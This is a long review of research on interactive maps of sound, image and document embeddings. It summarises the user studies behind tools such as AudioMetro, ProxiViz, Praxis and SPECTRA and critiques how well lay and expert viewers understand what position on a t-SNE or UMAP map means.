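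The researchers then combined the two ideas in a proximity grid. It starts with t-SNE positions and moves each sound to the nearest cell of a regular grid, or to the next free cell along a spiral if that one is occupied. For 100 sounds, the most compact grid has 10 rows and 10 columns. A finer grid leaves more empty cells and distorts the t-SNE layout less, but takes up more room. To choose a grid size, the researchers counted how many sounds had their true nearest neighbour in an adjacent cell. For some collections, no proximity grid did better on this count than alphabetical order.

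In the final experiment, 16 people searched for sounds in three collections using three layouts. All but two had studied or taught subjects such as sound design and film editing. Two layouts showed each sound as an icon whose brightness and outline reflected the sound's sharpness, a measure of how bright it sounds.

| Layout | Order | Icons | Mean search time | Rated efficiency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
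| Grid | Filename | No | 53.0 s | 1.87 |
| Album | Filename | Yes | 43.1 s | 3.75 |
| Metro | Similarity | Yes | 31.3 s | 4.12 |

Search was significantly faster with the metro layout than with the plain grid (p = .01). Frisson (2015), in *Designing Interaction for Browsing Media Collections (by Similarity)*, presents this as the main finding on search for AudioMetro, the browser built around that layout. But the metro layout differs from the plain grid in both icons and order. Only the comparison with the album layout isolates the effect of position, and that difference of about 12 seconds was not significant (p = .26). The experiment supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the similarity layout contributed.

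A proximity grid may help lay readers in another way, though nobody has measured this. It removes most of the white space, so viewers cannot mistake a t-SNE gap for a large difference, and it has fewer dense patches to produce the grouping effect. But a compact grid also puts some unrelated sounds side by side, so viewers who assume all neighbours are similar will be wrong more often.

The researchers also explained the layout to participants by comparing it to an underground railway map, on which a station has neighbours nearby and "friends" further along the line. This prepares people for the possibility that two similar sounds lie far apart, as happened with some nearest neighbours in the study. It is one of the few explanations of distortion that need no technical terms, though the experiment did not test whether anyone remembered it.

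MusicGalaxy, a music browser by Sebastian Stober and Andreas Nürnberger, addresses the same problem on the screen. When a user focuses on a song, the browser enlarges its nearest neighbours by the original features, wherever they are on the map. According to Richan and Rouat, this compared favourably with the usual panning and zooming in user studies. The result gives some support for linking a point to its true neighbours, but the advantage was in navigation, and people may not have understood why distant songs grew.

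Short experiments may underestimate all these designs. Gruber (2017) argues in *Design Space von Audio Sample Browsern* that similarity-based browsers differ so much from lists that people need time to learn them, but that most prototypes had only brief, one-off tests. Gruber instead developed a browser with two users over several months. This matters for professional tools, but exhibition visitors won't get that much practice.

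### Letting people choose the axes

A designer can leave the meaningless axes off an embedding map or replace them with meaningful ones. In *Freesound Explorer (old prototype)*, Font (2010) took the second approach for a large online collection of sounds. Users set targets for four aspects of the sound they wanted: its changes in loudness over time, timbre, tonal content and pitch. The software then showed the closest matches as points in two dimensions.

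Font's master's thesis compared three ways of placing these results: along axes that people chose from named sound properties, at positions computed by PCA, and at random. Participants were most successful at finding sounds when they chose the axes, and PCA did worse than random placement. Font chose not to measure speed, reasoning that people search in different ways.

Chosen axes are useful because a person can pick them to suit the task and can tell from their names what every position on the map means. Someone looking for a short, high-pitched click, for example, can put length on one axis and pitch on the other, then look in the corner for short, high sounds.

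More surprisingly, PCA did worse than a random layout. People may have noticed a pattern in one part of the map and wrongly applied it to the rest, whereas with a random layout they would soon have learned to ignore position. A simpler possibility is that PCA often puts many points near the centre, where they overlap, while random placement spreads them out. If so, we would learn little from this result about how people understand PCA.

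The result also does not directly apply to t-SNE and UMAP, which keep neighbours together better than PCA. The values in an embedding have no names, so a designer cannot simply offer them as axes. The software would have to measure properties such as loudness and pitch separately. A map with those axes would be easy to read, but it would show properties of the sounds instead of which sounds the model represents as similar.

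SoundTorch compromises by starting its self-organizing map with smooth gradients instead of random values, so sounds run roughly from tonal to noisy in one direction and from dull to bright in the other. Similar sounds still lie together, and a label such as "noisier" at one edge would be approximately true. An interface could also let viewers switch between an embedding map and a plot with named axes. If each sound moved visibly between its two positions, viewers could see which properties the sounds in each of the model's groups share. No published study has tested whether either option helps lay readers understand the positions better.

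### Sorting items and learning the computer's groups

People can also make the layout themselves. In a 2021 experiment on spatial labelling, Chia-Ming Chang, Chia-Hsien Lee and Takeo Igarashi asked non-experts (people without specialist knowledge of the images) to label pictures. The participants first grouped related images on an open canvas, then decided on the final labels. Their labels were more accurate than those made with an interface that had no canvas.

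These participants knew what nearness meant because they had decided it themselves. Arranging the images probably helped by making participants compare similar cases before labeling them. The result supports the idea that arranging things in space helps people think, but it does not show that people can interpret an arrangement made by a model.

Roma, Xambó and colleagues (2012) note in *Factors in human recognition of timbre lexicons generated by data clustering* that most work on sound maps never checks whether users understand the divisions on them. They tested this using 10,000 very short sounds, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 40 groups according to 162 measured properties. Each of 14 participants received six of these groups on a touch-sensitive table, with six example sounds in each. Participants listened to the examples, wrote notes to remember the groups, and then assigned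 20 new sounds to them.

The participants chose the right group for 44% of the sounds. Guessing would have given about 17%, so they had learned something about how the computer grouped the sounds. Most worked in or visited a computing department, and only four had no musical training, so the general public might do worse.

How participants listened seems to have mattered. Those who replayed the examples more often while sorting tended to do better (a correlation of .64), while replaying the new sound had little correlation with performance (.12). Of those who sorted more than half the sounds correctly, all but one kept comparing the new sound with the examples instead of relying on their notes. The three best performers also played several examples from a group in quick succession, which gave them a summary of the group.

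Some of the published p-values are too small to be credible for 14 people, probably because the researchers treated every sorted sound as an independent observation. For example, three participants listened to most of the table before they started, and the reported p-value for the extra time they took is below 0.000000000000001. The replay strategy is still worth copying because it is easy to support. A button that plays five sounds in a row from one area of a map would let people hear what those sounds have in common.

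The best performers all said they sorted sounds by source, such as a drum or a voice. This was also among the most popular approaches overall, so it does not explain their success. But it suggests that thinking about sources is not always a mistake, even when the computer has only acoustic measurements, because sounds from the same source often share acoustic properties.

The experiment used coloured boxes instead of a map, so it cannot show what position adds. The same task would work well with a map. Participants could hear a new sound and point to where it belongs, and researchers could compare spectrograms, photographs and plain dots by measuring how far the guesses fall from the sound's actual position.

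### Audio-map tools now in use

Recent tools combine many of these features. *Audio Atlas* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application that can display tens of millions of sounds on a t-SNE map. The embeddings come from CLAP, a model trained on sounds paired with written descriptions, so users can type a description and see the matching sounds. Clicking on a point plays the sound and lists its closest neighbours by embedding. A careful user could compare that list with the neighbours on the map and discover where the map distorts the embedding.

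The colours in Audio Atlas are easier to misread. Users can type a list of categories, and CLAP assigns every sound to one of them. Audio Atlas includes a map of environmental sounds on which the categories form clear coloured pockets. But CLAP determined both the position and the category of each sound, so some agreement is inevitable. A lay viewer would probably think the neat colours confirm that the groups are correct. Lanzendörfer and colleagues present examples of use but no user test.

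*FXplorer* (Chu, Smith and Pardo, 2026) presents a tool for exploring audio effects such as echo and distortion, and its intended users include novices. A user uploads a short recording, and the software makes about 100 versions of it with different effects and places them on a map. Users can switch between two layouts of the same versions, one based on CLAP and the other on a model of timbre. Switching could show people that "similar" depends on the model, which a single map doesn't show.

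When a user changes an effect, a faint marker also shows where the altered sound would lie. Users can learn what influences position by adding echo and watching the marker move, which is a more controlled test than the museum system allowed. PCA makes this possible because it can place new sounds without recalculating the old positions. Chu and colleagues leave user evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that novices draw the right conclusions.

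Kather, Haupert and colleagues (2026) built the third tool, *bacpipe*, for research on animal sounds. It offers 22 models, including VGGish, and a screen where users can explore UMAP maps, view spectrograms and play recordings. They designed it for deep learning experts and for ecologists who may have little programming experience. In their example, they turned about 100 hours of noisy recordings from a Dutch city into a map of some 100,000 points and isolated a handful of unknown bird calls from it.

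Ecologists may not be experts in machine learning, but they can read spectrograms, and they have the skill and a reason to check a suspicious cluster by ear. The example shows that such a map can help a specialist find rare sounds, but we can infer little from it about how a member of the public would interpret the same 100,000 points.

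## Prototypes that explain why an item sits where it does

Most viewers can't check a suspicious cluster by ear as the ecologists did, and a plain map doesn't show them why certain items are close together or where the map is wrong. Visualization researchers have built many tools to show one or both. Most work on tables with named columns, such as income or body mass, and the people who tested them were mainly data analysts.

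### Probing Projections

*Probing Projections* (2015), a project page by the Potsdam design research group UCLAB, points out that projections show whether items are similar but not why. They also hide their own errors, which inspires "false confidence". The tool that Stahnke, Dörk and colleagues built in response has four main functions and makes maps by multidimensional scaling, which draws all distances as close to scale as possible.

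The first function shows the approximation errors so viewers can see which positions to doubt. The second corrects the distances around a chosen item. A flat map can't show every distance correctly, but it can always show the distances from one item correctly, because each other item can be placed anywhere on a circle of the right radius around it. The distances among the other items may become less accurate, so the corrected map is only good for judging what is close to the chosen item. On a t-SNE map, the same correction would probably move many points a long way and break up the clusters.

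The other two functions help explain why items sit where they do. Viewers can select two groups, or let an algorithm find them, and compare their values in a separate histogram for each variable. They can also pick one variable and see its values as shades of grey across the map. If the shading runs smoothly from light to dark, that variable is closely related to the layout. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, note that the tool doesn't rank the variables, so users have to check them all to find the relevant ones. This is manageable with eight variables but not with hundreds.

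Stahnke and colleagues evaluated the prototype with data analysts, who were used to working with variables and distributions. A lay viewer would have to learn to read a histogram before using the prototype.

### Colouring the map by true distance

A mark on a doubtful point warns viewers but doesn't show them where the point belongs. Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, tested ProxiViz, a display that gives more help. As the viewer moves the mouse, the software takes the item nearest the pointer as a reference and colours the map by how much the other items differ from it in the original data. White means very similar, blue less so, and black least of all. A dark patch beside the reference reveals false neighbours, and a white patch far away reveals true neighbours that the projection has separated.

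The participants were 24 analysts with computer science backgrounds, who knew that projections contain errors. They answered questions about eight datasets, first with the plain map and then with ProxiViz. Half the questions were difficult, usually because the researchers had picked places where the map was misleading.

| Question | Gain in accuracy with ProxiViz | Gain on difficult questions | Time needed |
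|---|---|---|---|
| Is this item really an outlier, or mislabelled? | 16 points | 30–38 points | About twice as long |
| Do these two groups belong to one cluster? | 35 points | 74 points | About twice as long |
| How many clusters are there? | Not significant | Not significant | About three times as long |

Accuracy was close to 5% in the worst condition, almost certainly the plain map on difficult questions about whether two groups belonged together, where guessing would have given 50%. Even analysts who knew about projection errors believed what the map appeared to show. They were about equally confident with both displays, and their confidence had little to do with whether they were right.

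Everyone used the plain map first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. But Heulot and colleagues rotated and mirrored the maps to make them harder to recognise, and practice is unlikely to explain a gain of 74 points. ProxiViz did not help participants count clusters, because the colours changed with every mouse movement and participants had to remember many partial views.

The researchers did not recruit novices because they would have had to train them first. Even the analysts received about 20 minutes of introduction and training. But the rule behind the colours is simple enough to explain on a label, such as "the lighter a sound's colour, the more similar the computer rates it to the sound under your finger". ProxiViz also needs only the distances between items, so it would work just as well with the 128 unnamed numbers of a sound embedding. Of the techniques in this section,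 it looks like the best candidate for a test with museum visitors.

More recent tools, such as *LayerFlow* (2025) for maps of language-model embeddings, combine several visual signs of error. In preliminary interviews, three visualization experts and a computational linguist saw a benefit in combining the signs and struggled to name a single best one. The linguist suggested showing all of them at the start and letting users switch some off. That might suit specialists, but it would probably overwhelm someone who is still learning what position on the map means.

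### Changing the values or moving the point

People can also learn what influences an item's position by experimenting. *Exploring Dimensionality Reductions with Forward and Backward Projections* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2017) presents Praxis, a tool that offers two ways to do this. In forward projection, the user changes one of an item's values and watches its point move. In backward projection, the user drags the point and watches the values change. The paper's main example is a PCA map of 34 countries described by eight indices, such as life expectancy and student skills.

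With PCA, forward projection takes a single multiplication:

$$\Delta y = \Delta x \, E$$

Here $\Delta x$ lists the changes in the original values, $\Delta y$ is the movement on the map, and each of the two columns of $E$ contains the variables' weights on one axis. Suppose student skills have a weight of 0.6 on the horizontal axis, life expectancy has a weight of 0.8, and both have a weight of 0 on the vertical axis. Raising a country's student skills by one unit then moves it 0.6 units to the right.

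Backward projection solves the same equation for $\Delta x$. The equation has many solutions because there are eight values and only two coordinates, and Praxis uses the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. To move the country one unit to the right, it raises student skills by 0.6 and life expectancy by 0.8. Raising student skills alone by 1.67 would have the same effect, and Praxis does this if the user locks life expectancy. Users can also set limits on a value, and a shaded "feasibility map" then marks the places the point can't reach.

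Praxis draws a line through the selected point for each variable, so people don't have to try every variable themselves. These "prolines" show the path the point would take as the variable rises from its lowest to its highest value in the data. A long line means the variable strongly influences the point's position. In one example, prolines show that student skills are the main difference between Portugal and Korea.

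Twelve data scientists each did six tasks with Praxis, such as explaining why Portugal was far from other European countries. They completed 65 of the 72 tasks without help and six with help. They used prolines in 59 tasks, backward projection in 19 and forward projection in 15, so they mostly read the lines instead of moving points or changing their values. All twelve had at least a master's degree, and ten regularly used projections in their work. The study didn't compare Praxis with a plain map or a table of values, so it shows that analysts can use these techniques, but not how much the techniques help.

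A lay user who watches a point move across the map could easily mistake the movement for a forecast. In one task, for example, participants had to advise Chile on which single index to improve to reach a level of development like that of Greece. Praxis can calculate which change would bring Chile's point closest to that of Greece, but it can't predict what would happen in Chile, where better education might also affect incomes and health.

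These techniques need a fast way to place a changed item on an existing map, and backward projection also needs a way to reverse the computation. According to Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, the original t-SNE has no fast method for placing new items. Cavallo and Demiralp expect to extend the techniques to t-SNE once suitable methods exist, as they write in the later version of their work, *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration* (2018).

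Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, avoid the need to place new items. Around each item, they estimate how position on the map depends on the original values, using only items that are already there:

$$M(x + h) \approx M(x) + J h$$

$M(x)$ is the item's position, $h$ is a small change in its values, and $J$ plays the same role as the weights in PCA but differs from item to item. From $J$, the software calculates an importance score for each variable and a measure of how strongly the projection stretches or squeezes the item's surroundings. This addresses both open questions for t-SNE and UMAP as well as PCA. However, the estimate assumes that position changes smoothly with the values, which is doubtful where t-SNE has split a group. Meneses and colleagues evaluated FADEx through comparisons with other methods and case studies.

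### Describing a cluster by rules or in words

Viewers who notice a cluster usually want to know what its members have in common. *IXVC* (Bibal, Clarinval and colleagues, 2021) explains clusters with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the original variables that leads to one of the visible clusters. On a map of penguins, for example, a tree could describe one cluster as birds with long flippers and shallow bills. *DimBridge* (Montambault, Appleby and colleagues) likewise returns short logical rules when the user brushes over a pattern.

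Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) object in *DimVis* that decision trees quickly become too deep to read when there are many variables. In their tool, the user draws a loop around a cluster on a UMAP map, and the software trains an explainable boosting machine to distinguish the points inside the loop from the rest. This model adds up a separate score for each variable and for some pairs of variables. The user sees a bar chart of the most important variables and can click on one to see which of its values are typical of the cluster.

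Salmanian and colleagues demonstrate DimVis on medical data but report no user study. In their main scenario, an imaginary physician examines a cluster of patients split in two. The tool shows that insulin values are very low across the whole cluster, while skin thickness differs between the halves. It ranges from 0 to 8.25 millimetres in one half and is moderate in the other. The physician concludes that these differences explain the clusters.

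But a patient's skin fold can't be zero millimetres thick. In this widely used dataset, zeros in the two columns almost certainly stand for missing measurements, so the map probably groups patients by which tests they had. The physician's conclusion is therefore misleading even though the tool's ranking is correct, and a lay reader would be even less likely to notice the problem. An accurate rule also doesn't prove that a cluster is real, because the software describes whatever the user circles, even if it is only half of a group that the projection has split.

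Other tools explain parts of the map without the user having to select them. The method of Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025) automatically chooses the clusters worth explaining, which would help people who don't know where to look. *Scaling Up the Explanation of Multidimensional Projections* (Thijssen, Tian and Telea, 2023) colours each point by the variable whose variation among neighbouring points is smallest relative to its variation in the whole dataset. On a map of penguins, a patch in the colour for "flipper length" means that the penguins there have flippers of similar length.

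*LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of information into sentences for people without training in data analysis. The user circles a cluster, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, describes how it differs from the rest. The researchers compared giving the model summary statistics, a 20% sample of the rows, or all the rows.

Summary statistics gave the most reliable descriptions. With them, the model correctly reported that all customers in one cluster of bank data had a personal loan, whereas with the sample it wrote only that loans were "very common" and got another value wrong. The full data exceeded the model's input limit for two of the four datasets. The model did not recognise with any of the three methods that one cluster of penguins contained several species. Buchmüller and colleagues concede that the descriptions based on summary statistics are more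 technical and so less accessible to non-experts. They did no user study, so it is unclear whether the intended readers would understand either kind of description.

### When the variables have no names

Rules, prolines and histograms help only when people recognise the variables. On the museum's map of sounds, DimVis might show that a cluster has high values for variable 57 and low values for variable 102, which could be accurate but would mean nothing to a visitor or even an expert.

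Designers could shade the sound map by loudness or pitch, using the approach from Probing Projections. Visitors who suspected that loudness determined position could then check. The shading would show what correlates with position, which may not be what the model responded to. Designers could also let people change the recording instead of the embedding, as FXplorer does. This amounts to forward projection with a sound effect as the variable.

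Backward projection can also work without names if the software shows the result as an item. Cavallo and Demiralp trained a network to compress 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into two coordinates and to reconstruct an image from any position. When the user drags a 7 across the map, it gradually turns into a 1, looking like a 9 along the way. A sound version would need a network that generates a sound from a position, but VGGish only works in the other direction.

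A more general substitute is to look for recognisable concepts inside the embedding. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large set. To find out how much a concept contributes to the similarity of two images, they remove it from one embedding at a time and add up the losses:

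$$e_k = \big(f(a, b) - f(a_{-k}, b)\big) + \big(f(a, b) - f(a, b_{-k})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of embeddings $a$ and $b$, and $a_{-k}$ is $a$ without concept $k$. Suppose one shirt has 3 units of "stripes" and 1 of "collar", another has 2 of each, and the stripes and collar directions are at right angles. If similarity is the sum of the products, the similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Removing stripes from either shirt lowers it by 6, so stripes score 6 + 6 = 12, while collar scores 2 + 2 = 4. Stripes therefore account for three quarters of the similarity.

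The concepts have no names at first either. The software shows the image details that activate each concept most strongly, so people can see, for example, that they are all striped. In tests on clothing photographs, Roberts and colleagues also found a concept that seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background, which contributed to similarity although it has nothing to do with clothes. An equivalent tool for sounds might have helped the museum visitors who suspected that echoes affected where sounds were placed.

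The concept scores explained 94% of the variance in the actual similarity of image pairs under one common measure and 87% under another, so they are faithful to the model's measure of similarity. Roberts and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, so these results don't show whether people understand them. Their method also assumes that an embedding is a simple sum of concepts, an assumption other researchers have recently questioned.

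### Labels from language models

Word labels are quicker to take in than rows of examples. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labels each cluster of a UMAP map with two words. It uses a model that embeds images and words in the same space, averages the embeddings in the cluster, and picks the two words from a list that best match the average. CLAP, the model behind Audio Atlas, would allow the same for sounds. However, this method picks the best match even when no word on the list fits, so a poor label looks as certain as a good one. *PromptMap* (2025), a map of text prompts for generating images, shows more labels as users zoom in and an example image when they hover over a point, so they can check the label against the contents.

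*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) tested whether annotators who saw representative papers from a cluster could pick its label from a list that also contained random wrong ones. It reports that they did about as well with labels from a language model as with lists of typical keywords. The annotators also felt that the keyword lists took longer, though the study didn't measure the time.

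An annotator can sometimes pick the right label without understanding it. For the label "Plant Abscisic Acid Regulation and Dormancy Mechanisms", an annotator could find the matching papers by looking for the word "abscisic" in their titles. The label still tells a reader without botanical knowledge that the papers are about plants. But a map reader also has to tell a cluster from its neighbours, which is harder than telling it from random alternatives.

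Labels that a language model writes after reading the items describe what the items share, which may not be why the feature extractor grouped them. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) produces labels more directly from the representation. It averages the learned representations of up to 2,000 documents and has a language model turn the average into a field name of two or three words. Five language models, not human readers, judged how close these names came to the official ones.

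*Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that goes beyond labels and explains documents' positions in sentences. CAPE looks for clusters, denser subgroups, outliers and "bridging" documents between clusters. It then prompts GPT-4o with summaries of these documents and a description of their surroundings on the map. On a t-SNE map of 216 messages from online discussion groups, one message about borrowing a motorcycle lay between clusters. CAPE's explanation was that the message combined themes of travel and of buying and selling.

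Ten students, nine of them in computer science, compared CAPE's explanations with summaries that ignored position and with lists of keywords. They ranked CAPE first in 64 of 80 cases, the summaries in 16 and the keywords in none. They rated CAPE and the summaries about equally clear, but found CAPE more useful and better at conveying how a document related to its surroundings. The last result is to be expected, since only CAPE's texts mentioned the surroundings.

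The students rated how helpful the explanations seemed, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the students drew correct conclusions. This matters because CAPE doesn't check the map against the original embeddings. If t-SNE had put the motorcycle message between two clusters by accident, GPT-4o could still have found a theme that linked it to both. One student praised explanations of "why a document is placed where it's placed", but CAPE's only information about placement is the finished map.

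None of these projects reports a test on people known to be untrained, who would have the least reason to doubt a fluent explanation. Researchers could move a few documents to the wrong part of the map, generate explanations for their new positions, and check whether such readers notice anything wrong. They could give a second group the same texts with a list of each document's true nearest neighbours, to see whether the list makes the misplaced documents easier to spot.

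## Case studies of untrained people using maps for their own work

People who know the items on a map are more likely to notice when one is in the wrong place. Someone who has just recorded a kitchen tap knows which sounds the recording should be near, and has a reason to care if the map puts it elsewhere. In a few small studies, people used a map for their own purposes, or for purposes close to their daily work or lessons. Most had little or no training in machine learning. The researchers relied largely on observation and interviews, which are better for learning how people reason about a map than for measuring how much it helps them.

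### A map of household sounds

Smartphones can alert deaf people to common sounds such as doorbells, but they often make mistakes in individual homes. One man tried to add his own sound to his iPhone, which then reported knocking at the door when his roommate was cutting something with a knife. *SPECTRA* (Goodman, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025) presents a web application that lets deaf and hard-of-hearing people train a sound recogniser on recordings from their own homes. These users can't fully check their recordings by ear, so the software has to show them what they recorded.

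SPECTRA shows each recording as a waveform, which plots loudness over time, and as a spectrogram. Users can add written notes such as "bathroom sink", and a map shows how all the recordings relate to one another. To make the map, the software cuts each recording into one-second examples and turns each one into a spectrogram of 43 by 232 values. UMAP then reduces these 9,976 values to three coordinates. Each class of sound has its own symbol on the map. Users can rotate the map, hover over a point to read its label and note, and click on it to find the example in a list.

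Goodman and colleagues wanted the map to show outliers and easily confused classes. A point far from the others with its label might be mislabelled or contain an unexpected noise. Overlapping classes might be too similar for the recogniser to tell apart. The user can remove the outlier, merge the classes or record more examples, then redraw the map to see the effect.

The points on this map represent spectrograms, not the recogniser's own embeddings, so it isn't strictly an embedding map. The recogniser, a neural network that first learned to tell spoken words apart, receives the same spectrograms as input but may treat quite different examples as similar. If UMAP compares spectrograms value by value, two identical knocks will look different when one comes at the start of its one-second clip and the other at the end. A network of this type is usually less sensitive to such shifts. Goodman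 and colleagues chose the simpler method because it was fast, and acknowledge that the model's features might match human judgements of similarity more closely.

They also chose three dimensions because the clusters were easier to tell apart than on a flat map. But in the Santa Barbara experiments, viewers differed more in how they read three-dimensional displays than flat ones. Nobody has compared the flat and three-dimensional versions of SPECTRA's map.

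### How twelve people read the map

Twelve people used SPECTRA at home during a two-hour video call. Ten had hearing aids, cochlear implants or both. Five had some hands-on experience with machine learning, from a brief university project to regular use in research, though none had worked on audio models. Goodman and colleagues don't report separate ratings for the other seven.

A tutorial taught participants how to read the map: "Examples closer together are more similar, while those further apart are more different". The first half is good advice for UMAP, but the second half encourages people to read too much into wide gaps. Participants then recorded at least 30 seconds each of background noise, a closing door, a tap, a phone and two sounds of their choice, with a few substitutions.

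Participants rated the map's usefulness at 6.3 out of 7 on average. The waveforms scored 6.7, the spectrograms 5.1 and the notes a unanimous 7. Many participants took a tight cluster as a sign of good recordings. One man saw that his door recordings were close together and concluded that he had done a good job. He was right that they were consistent, but 30 identical slams would also form a tight cluster, and they would be poor training data for recognising a door being closed gently.

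Some participants thought the map showed more than it did. One woman described it as showing "how the model is looking at it", and the man with the door recordings said it helped him understand what was happening "under the hood". Both had machine learning experience. The mistake was easy to make because the map appeared on the page where they trained the model.

Another man wanted to skip testing the sound of knocking because he expected it to overlap with the closing door, but the recogniser told the two apart. Goodman and colleagues don't say whether he got this idea from the map, but such surprises are likely when a map and a recogniser measure similarity differently. The researchers advise designers to present the map as the model's perspective, not as the true boundaries between classes. To do this, designers would need to compute the map from the model's own features, which the researchers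 suggest for future work.

### Using the map together with waveforms

Participants worked in two ways. Some began with the waveforms or spectrograms, removed examples that looked flat or odd, and redrew the map to check their progress. Others began with the map, clicked on a point outside its group, and examined its waveform or spectrogram while trying to remember what had happened when they recorded it. One man realised that he had probably been talking while recording background noise, and a woman remembered putting her phone on the table. Another man preferred starting with the map because it showed all the examples together, whereas in the list he had to compare them one by one.

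These participants used the map to find an unusual example, and the waveform and their memory to explain it. Such an explanation is the second level of understanding, knowing why an item is where it is. The museum visitors who suspected echoes had a harder task because their sounds came from other people's videos, and they could only guess what the rooms had been like.

An outlier can also be worth keeping. One woman noticed that the beginning of a tap recording looked different, decided it was probably the water hitting the sink, and left it in. Participants who removed outliers until none remained may have thrown away useful examples like this. Goodman and colleagues warn that relying only on the map could cause overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly and does worse on new ones.

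It is hard to tell how many decisions the map changed. Participants removed 614 of their 3,243 examples, or 19%. (The published figure of 23% appears to be a percentage of the examples kept.) Goodman and colleagues regard the removals as evidence that the visualizations influenced people's choices. But 165 of the removals were made by the one man who said the map was not useful, and other participants relied mainly on the waveforms to choose what to remove. Participants redrew the map 4.5 times on average, but the researcher periodically prompted them to do so.

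The man who disliked the map had recorded his garage door from a distance. The recordings were so faint that they appeared among the background noise on the map, and removing examples didn't separate them. "Do I need a new [garage] door?" he asked. Eventually he worked out that the sound was too close to background noise and considered dropping it. The map had shown him a real problem, but not whether the door was too quiet to recognise or he had recorded it from too far away, which moving the microphone might have fixed.

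Other participants used the map to rethink their classes. One saw that "shower" and "faucet" overlapped and suggested combining them into "water running". Another remembered that his fridge recordings had formed two clusters, one for the ice dispenser and one for the water dispenser. He decided he would keep only the ice recordings, because the water sounded too much like the tap. These ideas are the best evidence in the study that people can turn a pattern on the map into a sensible decision. However, nobody trained a second model, so it is unclear whether the changes would have worked.

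By the end, participants felt confident about training a recogniser (6.3 out of 7 on average). But seven rated their understanding of how to improve its performance lower than before, while five rated it higher. The seven may have been confused, or they may have realised that the task was harder than it had looked in the tutorial. One participant asked for tips on what to look for on the map.

Software could give such tips by marking items that fit their cluster poorly. *Towards Supporting Interpretability of Clustering Results with Uncertainty Visualization* (Kinkeldey, Korjakow and Benjamin, 2019) proposes this for researchers at a natural history institution who want to find projects related to their own. The prototype places 100 projects on a grid with a shaded landscape behind them. A project sits on a hill if it is near the centre of its cluster in the original data, and in a basin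 if it is far from the centre. In one example, two projects in a basin have almost the same topics as each other but none of the cluster's main topics. Kinkeldey and colleagues point out that viewers might wrongly assume projects at the same height are related, when two projects can be equally far from the centre in different directions. They had not yet tested the design on its intended users.

### An earlier workshop without pictures of the sounds

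Before SPECTRA, Nakao and Sugano (2020), in *Use of Machine Learning by Non-Expert DHH People*, held a workshop for deaf and hard-of-hearing people who were not machine learning experts. Participants attended a lecture and then trained a sound recogniser. From observations and interviews, the researchers concluded that participants came to understand the technology in more detail and learned how to train a model with sounds.

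The system gave no visual feedback on the sounds. According to Goodman and colleagues, participants could make recordings or choose them from a library, but were unsure of the samples' content and quality. Some found it hard to define classes for sounds they knew about but couldn't hear. In 2021, Goodman and several of the same co-authors tested a recording app that showed waveforms. The waveforms helped people capture sounds, but people were still unsure about the quality of their collection as a whole.

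SPECTRA's map seems to fill this gap. After a last look at it before training, one participant said he felt "pretty good" about the remaining examples. But the three studies differed in participants, tasks and software, and everyone who used SPECTRA had the map. The notes, the researcher's help or the familiar surroundings could also have made people more confident.

Goodman and colleagues did not formally analyse the participants' recognisers, so even a rating of 6.3 for the map doesn't show that it led to better ones. To find out, researchers could run a fairly simple comparison in which they hide the map from half the participants, then test everyone's recogniser on new recordings from the same homes. This would also show whether removing outliers improves a recogniser or makes it too narrow.

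### Crime analysts without an explanation

Researchers often assume, as Heulot and colleagues did, that people need training to interpret a projection. Jäckle, Stoffel and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interpretation of Dimensionally-reduced Crime Data* with three analysts from a law-enforcement agency. The analysts worked with tables of data every day but had no training in projection methods, and only one had learned basic statistics. The researchers demonstrated the controls on another dataset but did not explain what positions on the map meant.

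The map showed 1,000 crime reports from San Francisco, dated from Monday 25 July to Monday 1 August 2016. It used multidimensional scaling on named attributes, such as the type of crime, the day and the police district. The distance between reports $A$ and $B$ was an average over $n$ attributes:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, d_i(A,B)$$

For an attribute such as district, $d_i$ is 0 if the two reports match and 1 if they don't. For a numeric attribute, it is the difference on a rescaled range. The analyst can set each weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Suppose two thefts happened on different days and in different districts, at times a quarter of the range apart. The four differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0.25, which gives a distance of 0.56 if all weights are 1. Setting the weight for the day to 0 reduces the distance to 0.31, so the two points can move closer together.

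The analysts had to find a pattern among the days, explain why Monday stood apart, describe the rest of the week, and look for patterns in places and types of crime. They could move a lens over the map to list the days, districts or crime types of the points inside it. They took 30 minutes on average to finish all four tasks, and spent half of that time on the first task and on checking their own ideas. All three added or removed attributes to find out what separated two clusters, although nobody had told them this would work. One analyst changed the weights in steps of 0.2 to follow small movements.

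Jäckle and colleagues conclude that people can understand such maps without training in statistics or projection. This conclusion is too broad, because it rests on three analysts who received spoken clues when they got stuck. The researchers do not report how many clues they gave. One analyst also had trouble drawing conclusions from the correlations on the map.

The analysts had experience of crime analysis but could not rely on knowledge of individual cases, because their own data were too sensitive to use in the study and the researchers expected the pattern in the last task to be new to them. Before starting the first task, all three reduced the map to the attributes of a well-known model of crime based on time, place and opportunity. They also knew what every attribute meant, unlike a museum visitor looking at a map of 128 unnamed numbers. The lens also made the tasks easier, since anyone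 who moves it over a cluster and reads "Monday" knows what the cluster contains, even without understanding what distance on the map means.

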